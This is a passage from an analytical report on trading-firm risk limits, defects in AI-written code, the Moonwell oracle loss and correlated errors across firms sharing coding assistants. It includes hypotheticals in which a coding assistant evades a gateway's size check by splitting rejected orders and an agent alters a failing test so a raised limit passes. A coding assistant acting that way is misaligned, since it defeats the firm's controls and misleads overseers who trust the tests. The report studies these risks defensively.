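The simplest way for a limit to fail is for someone to set it too high. When a tight limit blocks a good order, a trader complains the same day, but a loose limit causes no trouble until there is a fault. Citigroup's price threshold, which staff loosened in 2020 and forgot about, is a typical case.

ESMA's statistics would help, but a control that has never triggered may be either well placed or too loose to ever trigger. Estimating how much the firm would lose before the limit triggers, as the table of Knight's figures does, is more informative. By this estimate, a $1 billion limit would still have let Knight lose $69 million, even though it is far below the firm's $6.65 billion position.

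The right limit also changes with the market. When the order book thins to a tenth of its usual depth, a fixed cap on order size is in effect ten times looser. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits for changes in price and liquidity. ESMA considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure the effect of their own orders during the day and update the controls accordingly.

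### Wrong orders inside the limits

Order limits catch extreme orders, but many wrong orders are not extreme. A market maker that trades $500 million a day at prices that are wrong by 0.1% loses up to $500,000 a day, even though every order is within a 2% collar. The unauthorised model settings at Two Sigma also led to orders that were wrong but not extreme. A loss limit may eventually catch such errors, if the firm calculates its losses from correct prices.

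Orders sent in the wrong direction are easier to catch when they accumulate. Suppose a program should sell 10,000 shares at $40 to close a position, but a reversed sign makes it buy them. The position doubles from $400,000 to $800,000, and the program tries again with twice as many shares. Four purchases take the position to $6.4 million, and a $10 million limit blocks the fifth. If the program gets the direction wrong only once, on a small order, the position stays far below the limit. The gateway can compare the child order's side with the parent's, but this won't help if the order management system has already recorded the wrong side.

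### Faults in the limits themselves

Limits are also software, and programmers sometimes break them. A cleanup of Citigroup's router, for example, switched off its duplicate-order check. Limits also need data, and in 2022 Citigroup's warning about the basket's value didn't have the data it needed. The gateway above rejects an order when the price is missing or old. This is safer than using a default, but a broken data feed can then stop the whole firm from trading.

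The gateway also needs its own data sources. In 2011, Knight generated live quotes from test data, and a price collar that took its reference price from the same data would have approved them. The SEC noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. In the wrong-unit example, a gateway that read the same configuration line as the router could make the same mistake. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and clearing members, and to do so in real time when those parties supply the information in real time. This can expose an error that all the firm's internal programs share.

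ESMA suggests hard-coding the limits inside the algorithm where possible, so that nobody can enter an order above them. This makes it harder for a trader to change a limit, but it puts the limit in the same program as the logic it is meant to restrain, where one careless edit could change both. The risk is greater with a coding assistant that can edit the whole file. A firm can also set limits in a separate gateway, as the FCA saw at many firms, which avoids this risk if different people control the gateway and the algorithm.

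Code can still evade separate limits by accident. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a router because the gateway keeps rejecting its orders. The assistant might add code that splits each rejected order in half and tries again. The errors would stop because every piece passes the size check. The cumulative check would pass too, because the pieces add up to exactly the parent order. Only a limit on the parent order would stop an order that was too large from the start.

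### Positions left open after a shutdown

A kill switch cancels orders but cannot undo trades. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of an exchange-traded fund and is selling index futures to hedge it. It has sold $20 million of futures when someone hits the switch. The firm now holds $30 million of the fund without a hedge, and a 2% fall in the market costs it $600,000. If the program was working properly, the firm would have avoided this loss by leaving it running.

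Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, to have another way of managing outstanding orders and positions, and to test these arrangements every year. Staff may need to hedge by hand quickly, which is legally risky if the firm has not yet disclosed its error, as Everbright's insider trading penalty showed.

One compromise is a shutdown mode that still accepts orders to reduce a position. It works only if the firm's record of its positions is correct. A program relying on the delayed figures from Knight's monitor could have bought shares the firm was trying to sell.

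## Defects in AI-written code and which controls catch them

Pre-trade limits catch some kinds of defect much better than others, so it matters which kinds AI-written code contains.

### What researchers have counted

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) now covers 126 peer-reviewed studies up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the code gives a wrong result or does the wrong job, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, such as mishandled errors and code that is slow or hard to maintain, appear in about 59%. Syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running, appear in 48%.

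These figures are the shares of studies that report each type of bug, so they don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong. Many of the models are also old. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 85% of the studies, while the Claude and Gemini families each appear in fewer than 10%.

Most of these bugs also occur in code that people write. One example in the survey would be expensive in finance. A model wrote a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) for a lease agreement with amounts in dollars, but the contract held them all in ether, a cryptocurrency. A program with this bug can run without any error message.

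*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions from open-source Python, Java and C projects with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of the same functions. The AI versions were about half as long. In C, for example, they averaged 11 lines, against 26 for the human originals. The paper suggests that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they saw only a short description, while the programmers may have added many of those checks after something went wrong.

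The researchers then searched both sets with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. In Python and Java, the tools flagged more security problems, and more severe ones, in AI-written code than in human code, but in C they flagged fewer high-severity memory errors in the AI-written code. An earlier study of Python and Java, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), counted about 4,000 fewer defective samples from AI than from people in Python, but 22,000 more in Java. Neither study covered C++, which trading firms often use for their fastest programs.

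Most of the models in these comparisons are also well behind current ones. As a check, Improta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the tools found defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. But the researchers had picked tasks on which earlier code tended to have problems, and some of the defects the tools count can be as harmless as an unused parameter.

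### Code that fails quietly

In trading, how a program fails can matter more than how often. A program that crashes stops sending orders and staff notice, but one that carries on with a wrong value may trade all day.

Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-written code tends to return wrong results instead of crashing because of how the models are trained. People rate a model's answers during training, and they probably mark down a program that crashes more than one that returns a slightly wrong result, so the model may learn to write code that keeps running.

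Suppose a coding assistant writes the function that supplies a market maker's program with the latest price:

```
def latest_price(security):
    try:
        return feed.read(security)
    except Exception:
        return last_price[security]
```

If reading the data feed fails for any reason, the last two lines return the previous price. Programmers call this swallowing an error. A reviewer may see it as a sensible precaution, and it is one if the feed fails for a millisecond. But if the feed stays down, the program keeps quoting the same outdated price and nobody gets a warning. Without those lines, the program would stop with an error.

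Parris built a scanner that looks for patterns like this and ran it on 955 files from changes attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files, matched by programming language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 high-severity findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files did worse in all three languages tested. The largest gap was in error handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and the two groups were about level on several other checks.

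This is reasonable but not strong evidence of a tendency. Parris proposed the hypothesis, chose the checks and wrote the scanner, and some of the patterns it flags are intentional. A few files can also change the result a lot. In a smaller pilot, human-written TypeScript looked worse than AI-written TypeScript until Parris removed one file, which had 22 of the 32 high-severity findings. The explanation about training is still untested, and Parris suggests testing it by comparing models before and after training on human feedback.

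Of the studies by Parris and Improta's group, one finds error handling that hides faults and the other finds too little error handling. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies examined different kinds of code. Improta's group had older models write single functions from a description, while Parris scanned whole files from changes that agents had made to real projects. For a trading firm, missing error handling is often the safer of the two faults, because the program is more likely to stop.

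### The case for AI-written code

Studies that follow AI-written code after a project accepts it are more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests, or proposed changes, in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 11.5% of the accepted human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for three other agents were close to the human rate.

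*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared individual commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits in the same projects, but they reverted commits by the agent OpenHands 34% more often. In files where a person later fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the change just before the fix about a third as often as its share of all commits would predict.

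*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found mostly negligible differences between agents and people in how often their changes led to bugs. The agents' rate fell significantly between the second and third quarters of the study period, possibly because the agents had improved. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), however, found that AI-written commits introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed, although they removed slightly more untidy code than they added.

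On balance, code from a good agent seems about as reliable as human code in projects that review it. But developers may give agents the simpler jobs. Revert counts also include only the defects that somebody noticed. A programmer would have no reason to revert the price function above until the feed failed, which might be more than 90 days later.

AI can also reduce defects by finding them and by writing tests that people would have put off. Developers already use agents for many repairs. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 55% of Claude Code's commits had messages that suggested a bug fix, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. These figures don't measure how many defects the agents found themselves.

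More tests help only if they check the right things. When Parris scanned six business systems built with AI tools, the scanner reported 563 cases in which tests of failures lagged behind tests of normal operation. A trading system with this problem might have dozens of tests for a working data feed and none for a feed that goes down.

### Trading strategies that run and do the wrong thing

In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) tested directly whether models write the trading program that a trader asks for. They generated strategies from a library of standard parts, such as entry signals and stop-losses, so they had a correct program for each one. A language model described each strategy in the informal language of a trading desk, and the model under test wrote a program from that description. They then ran the correct program and the model's program on the same two years of 15-minute bitcoin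 prices and compared their positions.

They called a result a silent failure if the program ran but its position matched the correct one less than 90% of the time, counting only the steps at which at least one program held or wanted a position. On 200 strategies, Claude Opus 5.5 produced:

| Result | Strategies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position at every step | 115 | 57.5% |
| Small differences | 30 | 15% |
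| Silent failure | 55 | 27.5% |
| Program did not run | 0 | 0% |

The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini failed silently on 71% of the same strategies. The weaker models also did worse when a program had to store a value, such as an entry price, for a long time. Opus 5.5 did not, so some of the difficulty is already disappearing.

Misunderstanding the request was not the main problem, at least for the cheaper models. When Wang and colleagues gave them a list of the standard parts to choose from, three of the four identified about 94% of the details correctly. But even when a model had understood the strategy perfectly, its program failed silently 79% of the time.

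One mistake they found was a stop-loss that kept moving. Suppose a program buys at $100 and should sell if the price falls 2%. A faulty version recalculates the 2% from the latest price at every step. If the price falls by 1% at each of ten steps, the correct program sells at about $98 during the third step. The faulty one doesn't sell, because no single step is a 2% fall, and it still holds the position when the price reaches about $90.40. On a $1 million position, the loss is about $96,000 instead of $20,000.

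The test was harsh in that the models had one attempt, a short and slangy description, and no tests to run. Some descriptions may also have been ambiguous, and a single late exit can change many later positions. However, the test may have favored Opus 5.5, which had helped write the library and instructions. A firm that gives its agent a precise specification should get better results, but it would still need to check the program's output against a known answer to find the remaining failures.

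Having another model read the code is a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5.5's programs to an AI judge from an earlier benchmark, and it approved all 200, including the 55 silent failures. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong strategy, so it could recognise a wrong strategy, but it missed faulty stop-losses in programs that followed the right one. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than the one it was checking, so a current model might do better.

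*QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 trading strategies, most of them from online forums and a charting website. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 75.8% of the tasks at the first attempt and 97.5% when it could use error messages to try again up to ten times. An AI judge made the final check, so some of those passes were probably silent failures. Across all the models, 17.8% of first attempts produced a program that ran on past data but never traded.

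A test on past data may not reveal the problem either. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) points out that one misused parameter can produce a plausible but wrong profit curve. A researcher who has never seen the correct curve has nothing to compare it with.

### The Moonwell loss, February 2026

The clearest public example of a financial loss involving AI-written code comes from Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending protocol, which is a set of programs on a blockchain that make loans without a bank. Borrowers deposit crypto tokens as collateral, and if the collateral falls too far in value, other users can repay part of the loan and take the tokens at a small discount. Moonwell gets token prices from programs called oracles.

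One of the tokens is cbETH, which represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn a return. On 15 February 2026, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. To get the price in dollars, the oracle should have multiplied the two exchange rates:

```
intended:  price = cbETH_in_ether * ether_in_dollars
released:  price = cbETH_in_ether
```

The released version reported about 1.12, which Moonwell treated as $1.12. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". The lease that a model priced in ether had a similar fault, in that the number was correct but in the wrong currency.

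Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH worth $22,000 and borrowed $11,000. At the wrong price, the collateral would be valued at $11.20, so anyone could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens. The borrower would still owe almost $11,000 with no collateral to secure it, which lenders call bad debt.

Users took 1,096 cbETH in this way, worth about $2.4 million, which Moonwell's programs had priced at about $1,200. This left the protocol with $1.78 million of bad debt. Its monitoring detected the wrong price, and the project quickly capped new deposits and loans. But it could not stop people from taking the collateral on existing loans, because any correction to the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

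A project contributor submitted the faulty change with Claude Opus 4.6 credited as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) counts the loss as an AI incident for this reason. The credit shows that the model worked on the change, but not that it wrote the faulty line. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor first blamed the model, but later said that even a senior developer could have made the mistake. The auditor still faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough.

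Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy made a similar point to Protos' readers. An automated test of the whole system would have caught the error regardless of who wrote the code. Claude could have written that test, but nobody had included a check that prices were sensible. A run-time check would have worked too. The reported price was 99.95% below the real one, so even a very loose limit on price changes could have blocked it.

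Moonwell also had similar failures that nobody has linked to AI. Protos counts three oracle failures in six months, which together left more than $7 million of bad debt. In November 2025, an oracle valued a token that normally tracks the price of ether at 1.65 million ether, or about $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, an attacker was using the error to borrow huge amounts, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. A project that accepts such a price has a problem with its controls, whether or not it uses a coding assistant.

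Moonwell is not a trading firm, and the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 were not written for lending protocols. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a loss at a regulated trading firm to AI-written code. This is only weak reassurance, because firms rarely explain their smaller losses and regulators can take years to publish their findings. The SEC's order on the NYSE's skipped auctions came out more than three years after the event. An order may also describe the defect without mentioning who or what wrote the code.

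### Which limits stop which defects

The limits at a firm's gateway would stop some of these defects at the first bad order and never notice others:

| Defect | Limit most likely to stop it | How it can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Maximum order size or value; comparison with the parent order | The order is too small instead of too large, or the parent order has the same error |
| Wrong sign | Comparison with the parent order's side; position limit | The program makes one small mistake and does not repeat it |
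| Rounding | Comparison with the parent order's quantity | The error is in the price and far smaller than the price collar |
| Stale data | Check on the age of the price; position limit | The gateway uses the same old price, or the market has moved only a little |
| Swallowed error | Independent check in a separate gateway | The swallowed error is in the gateway |
| Missing order, such as a stop-loss that never sells | Loss limit; live monitoring | The loss limit is loose, or it uses a wrong price |
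| Altered test | None directly | Any of the defects above reaches the live system |

Moonwell's missing multiplication would be one of the easier defects for a trading firm to stop. If a program offered to sell a $2,200 token for $1.12, any working price collar would block the order. If it used the wrong price to decide how many tokens to buy with $10,000, it would order about 8,900 instead of 4 or 5. That order would be worth almost $20 million at the market price, so a limit on order value should stop it. But the gateway that enforces the limit must not use the program's price, because at $1.12 a token it would value the order at $10,000 and let it through.

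Rounding errors can be obvious or almost invisible. Suppose a router splits an order for 1,000 shares into three and rounds each part up to 334. The third part would bring the total to 1,002, so a gateway that compares child orders with the parent rejects it and disables the router. The firm learns of the two-share error immediately. Now suppose a market maker's program rounds its selling prices down to the cent when it should round them up. On a $40 stock, each price is one cent, or 0.025%, too low, which is far inside a 2% collar. If the firm sells five million shares a day, it gives up $50,000 a day without triggering any limit on single orders.

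The price function that swallowed its errors falls between these cases. Suppose the feed fails when a stock is at $40.00 and the market then falls to $39.70. The program keeps offering to buy at $39.99, and other traders sell to it. Its bid is within 1% of the market price, so the collar lets every order through. A $10 million position limit stops the buying after a loss of about $73,000. The gateway could stop the buying sooner by rejecting orders when the price is out of date, but only if it knows the price's age. The function returns a price without a time, so a gateway that relied on it could not detect the problem.

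The defects in *MintEval* are harder to stop with limits, because many of them lead to the wrong position through orders of normal size and price. With the moving stop-loss, the program fails to send an order, so a gateway has nothing to check. A limit on the strategy's total loss would eventually stop the losses. For the $1 million position, a limit of $30,000 would cut the loss by about two-thirds, but the firm would have to set such a limit for each strategy. The loss would probably be too small to trigger a limit for the whole firm.

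Swallowed errors and altered tests are most dangerous when they affect trading limits. Suppose the gateway looks up the firm's current position before each order, and an assistant has written the code so that a failed lookup returns zero. Orders then pass the position limit however large the firm's real position is, for as long as the lookup fails. Or suppose a test checks that the gateway rejects an order for $6 million. An agent mistakenly changes the limit from $5 million to $50 million, and the test fails. The agent then raises the test's order to $60 million so that the test passes, which leaves the limit ten times higher than the firm believes.

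## Shared coding assistants and correlated errors across firms

A firm's trading limits contain the damage from a defect in its own code. If twenty firms run code with the same defect, each can stay within its limits while their combined orders move the market. The likelihood of this depends largely on whether programmers or models working separately tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers began measuring that tendency long before language models could write code.

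### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and acts on the answer most of them give. The method works well only if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely. If two independent versions each fail on one input in 1,000, they both fail on one in a million.

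In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

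Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then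 all involved students from both universities.

The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degree courses. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding has held up well since, including when AI wrote the programs instead of students.

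In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test of 200 cases. These programs then ran on a million inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. That ratio looks lower than the one from 1986, but one very faulty program accounts for roughly three-quarters of the expected figure.

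Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. If two points are 10 units apart and a third is 1 unit above the midpoint between them, a circle with a radius of 5 contains all three. But many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13 because the points are nearly in a line. Such a program reports that the points don't fit inside a circle with a radius of 8, although they do.

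Using a different programming language did not prevent the mistake, and neither did using a different agent, except for OpenAI's Codex. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. None of Codex's 11 accepted programs failed, so a better model may not share the common mistake.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131 when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. But the worst groups failed 419 times per million, because at least two of their three programs shared a mistake.

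### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A result from a single specification with one awkward piece of geometry could be a special case. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. They took only the programs that failed some of their tests and compared which tests each pair failed. On ordinary inputs, the failures of 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, the figure was 72%.

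The choice of model mattered most. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent programs would have given, but only 24% when the same model wrote all five. Prompt style made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. This suggests that different prompts may not be enough to keep firms' code different.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Programs can therefore share a mistake but fail on different inputs. This is slightly reassuring for a market, since firms using such programs would not all go wrong at the same moment.

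Researchers disagree about whether better models make less similar errors. In Nogueira's tests, the stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones had in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the reverse in multiple-choice answers from several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

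Kim's group examined whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira's group examined whether two programs fail the same tests. Nogueira's group also left out the very largest models. Neither study settles how the best current coding models compare, and those are the ones a trading firm would want to use.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a market of up to twenty firms, though the firms were hiring rather than trading. Each firm picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant looks unsuitable to every model. But the result shows that using different models gives far less variety than the number of models suggests.

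Studies of security flaws suggest that different AI models share many weaknesses, but not all. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Of 17 types of flaw, nine appeared in code from all three and 14 in code from at least two. All three wrote e-mail programs with overly broad error handling, a flaw similar to the code that hides a failed price feed. The study covered only nine scripts and used an AI tool to review them. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found consistent vulnerabilities across models and identified their training data as the most plausible source.

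However, Gao and colleagues concluded from their survey that different models tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that each model repeats its own security flaws across unrelated applications, and that the patterns differ enough to tell the models apart. Nearly half of the flaws from one model, Composer, remained when the request was reworded.

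Together, the studies suggest that firms using the same model are the most likely to share a defect, but that firms using different models would still share some. The number of trading firms using the same assistant for the same kind of code therefore matters a great deal.

### The arithmetic for twenty firms

A small amount of sharing greatly changes the odds of a mass failure. Suppose an exchange introduces a new feature and twenty firms each write code to use it, each with a 1% chance of releasing a serious defect. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

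If the firms' chances are independent, the probability that exactly *k* of them have the defect is:

```
C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 - k)
```

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms out of twenty. Adding this up for every *k* from 5 to 20 gives a chance of about 1 in 730,000 that five or more firms have the defect.

Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's 1% chance of releasing the defect comes from a mistake that the same assistant makes for all of them, and the other 0.9% comes from the firm's own errors. All twenty firms then release the defect together about once in 1,000 features, which makes a mass failure about 700 times as likely. The average number of defective firms per feature is still 0.2.

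| Share of each firm's risk that comes from one common cause | Chance that five or more firms have the defect |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 730,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

No firm could notice the change from its own records, because its defect rate stays at 1%. The market would even look slightly safer most of the time. The share of features with a defect at one or more firms falls from 18% when defects are independent to 17% when a tenth of them are shared, because shared defects occur at all the firms at once.

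The calculation assumes that a shared mistake gets past every firm. Suppose instead that the assistant puts the same mistake in all twenty first drafts once in 1,000 features, and that each firm's own tests have an 80% chance of catching it. When this happens, four firms release the mistake on average, and the chance per feature that five or more do is about 1 in 2,700. If each firm's tests catch 95% of such mistakes, the chance falls to about 1 in 390,000, close to the odds for independent firms. Good separate testing is therefore the best defence against a shared assistant. But if the assistant also writes the tests, it may misread the feature in the same way both times, and the odds move back towards 1 in 1,000.

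### What a market event would also require

Twenty firms with the same defect would not necessarily disturb the market. Several other conditions would also have to hold:

- The firms must be using the faulty lines in live, market-facing systems. A defect in a function that nobody calls does nothing.
- The same event must trigger the defect at many firms at nearly the same time.
- The firms' orders must push prices in the same direction, or the firms must all stop quoting together.
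- The orders must be large compared with the depth of the market, yet pass each firm's own limits.

The conditions are not independent, because some events would satisfy more than one of them. If they were independent and each held one time in four, a market event would be 256 times less likely than the shared defect, and the earlier 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 256,000.

The hardest condition to judge is whether one event would trigger the defect at many firms at once. Knight Capital's broken counter did no harm for seven years because nothing triggered it. Twenty firms with the same dormant defect would usually release and trigger it on different days, and the first firm's loss might warn the rest. But a few events affect every firm at once, such as a data feed stopping or an exchange changing its rules. The retail programme that Knight was preparing for opened to all its users on the same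 morning.

It can be hard to tell whether a shared error would slow a price move or worsen it. If twenty market makers used the function that keeps returning an old price when the feed fails, and their feeds failed while prices were falling, they would all keep buying at the old price. This would slow the fall at first, but the market makers would lose money. They would then reach their position limits one after another and stop buying, and the market would lose demand it had come to rely on.

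Small errors at many firms could add up to a large one. In May 2022, Citigroup's mistaken sales of $1.4 billion on a holiday morning coincided with a 4% fall in European shares. Twenty firms selling $70 million each would sell the same total, and $70 million could be well within a large firm's limits.

Correlated errors are most likely in the code that connects firms to an exchange. The experiments described above gave every program the same specification. Trading firms mostly write to their own specifications, but all members of an exchange use the same technical manual, and the exchange sets the date when they start using it. An ambiguous sentence in the manual could have the same effect as the circle problem. Many such defects would only make the exchange reject the orders, so the firm would lose business but prices would not move. If enough market makers lost their connection at once,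 however, the market would lose much of its depth.

An attacker could also supply the missing trigger. If the same assistant has left the same security flaw in several firms' systems, one person can exploit all of them at a chosen moment. The repeated, model-specific flaws described above would help an attacker who knows which model wrote a firm's code guess where to look, even without seeing the code.

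### Crowded strategies and supplier outages

A firm would need different defences against shared bugs, crowded strategies and outages at a shared supplier, though people often discuss these risks together.

In a crowded strategy, many firms hold the same positions for the same reasons, and their programs work as intended. In the second week of August 2007, many US funds that picked shares by statistical model lost heavily over three days, then regained much of it on the fourth. The usual explanation, which Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT set out soon afterwards, is that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. The sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings, and some of them had to sell too. Reviewing code could not have prevented these losses. To protect itself, a firm can only hold smaller positions, borrow less, or try to find out how many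 others own the same shares.

Language models could make crowding worse if they choose the trades. In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, built a simulated stock market with language models as the traders. The models followed the strategies in their prompts, such as buying whatever had been rising. He warned that similar prompts could lead to correlated behaviour that affects market stability.

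Both risks arise when a researcher leaves part of a strategy for the assistant to fill in. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to data-science contests on Kaggle. Many of the programs need an arbitrary starting number, or seed, for their random choices. The number 42 was already a popular joke among programmers, and its use grew much faster after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42.

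Burtch found that the programs had become more alike in wording but not in general approach. He suggests that people still choose the method but leave small details to the assistant, which fills in common defaults. Those details can matter in trading. Suppose a hundred researchers ask for a strategy that sells when a price drops below its recent average, without saying how many days to average. If the assistant usually fills in 50, many of their programs will sell on the same day, and tests will find no bug in any of them.

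An outage at a shared supplier is a separate risk. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The customers all ran the same component and received the update within a short time. If a coding assistant's supplier went offline, the programs the assistant had already written would keep running, but the firm would lose the assistant's help. This would hurt most if staff needed it to repair a live fault. Firms also release AI-written code on their own schedules, so the damage from a bad suggestion would be more spread out over time than the damage from CrowdStrike's update.

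### The regulators' concern and the firms' reply

Regulators have focused mainly on models that make decisions. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that similar models and data at many trading firms could lead to herding, in which firms all buy or sell together, and make flash crashes more likely. It wants tests of whether models react in the same way at the same time, and it asks supervisors to examine how algorithms interact as well as how each one behaves. Its example is a false post on X in April 2025 about a pause in US tariffs, after which the S&P 500 swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes. The episode shows how fast a market can react to one signal, but people read the post too, so it is hard to say how much the similarity between trading programs contributed.

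The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) raises a similar worry about firms taking increasingly correlated positions. It also describes common weaknesses in widely used models that could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. A year later the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was simulating AI's risks to the financial system, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

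The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, was most immediately concerned about the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk. In an FSB (2026) statement, he stressed the need for resilience at technology companies that serve many financial firms.

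None of this is directly about AI-written code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) comes closest, arguing that if one or a few AI systems wrote most software, programs from different organisations would become more alike and share the weaknesses those systems tend to introduce. The paper notes that software already relies heavily on shared code, so AI assistants would add to an existing problem. It also suggests that telling models to vary their work might be enough to solve it. Nogueira's results cast doubt on this, since asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed.

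The counterargument is that trading firms differ in the ways that matter here. Their code, data and prompts are private, and they make money partly by doing what their competitors don't. Jane Street writes in a language that few others use, and Optiver rewrote parts of its own component to suit its agent. Burtch's finding that approaches stayed diverse supports this, especially since Kaggle's contests also reward standing out. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent rise in code similarity in 50 long-lived open-source projects. However, it compared functions within each project, so its result can't show whether different organisations' code is converging.

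The reply is convincing for trading strategies, where a firm has thought hard about what it wants, but much weaker for routine code. Few people specify how long a program should wait before treating a price as out of date, or what it should do when a message arrives twice. Programmers leave these choices to the assistant, and the choices lead to several of the defects that are hard to stop with limits, such as swallowed errors.

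Private code might still reduce correlated errors across firms, because an agent that can read a firm's existing programs will often copy their patterns. None of the studies here tested this, since all the experiments started without existing code.

Firms also have little reason to choose different assistants to protect the market. In Nogueira's study, the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the strongest model alone reached 0.98. A firm that wants the fewest defects should therefore pick the strongest model, and so should its competitors. Each would have fewer defects, but a larger part of the remaining risk would be shared. If the average defect rate fell by half while the common share rose from 1% to 10%, the chance of a mass failure in the twenty-firm example would still rise about fivefold.

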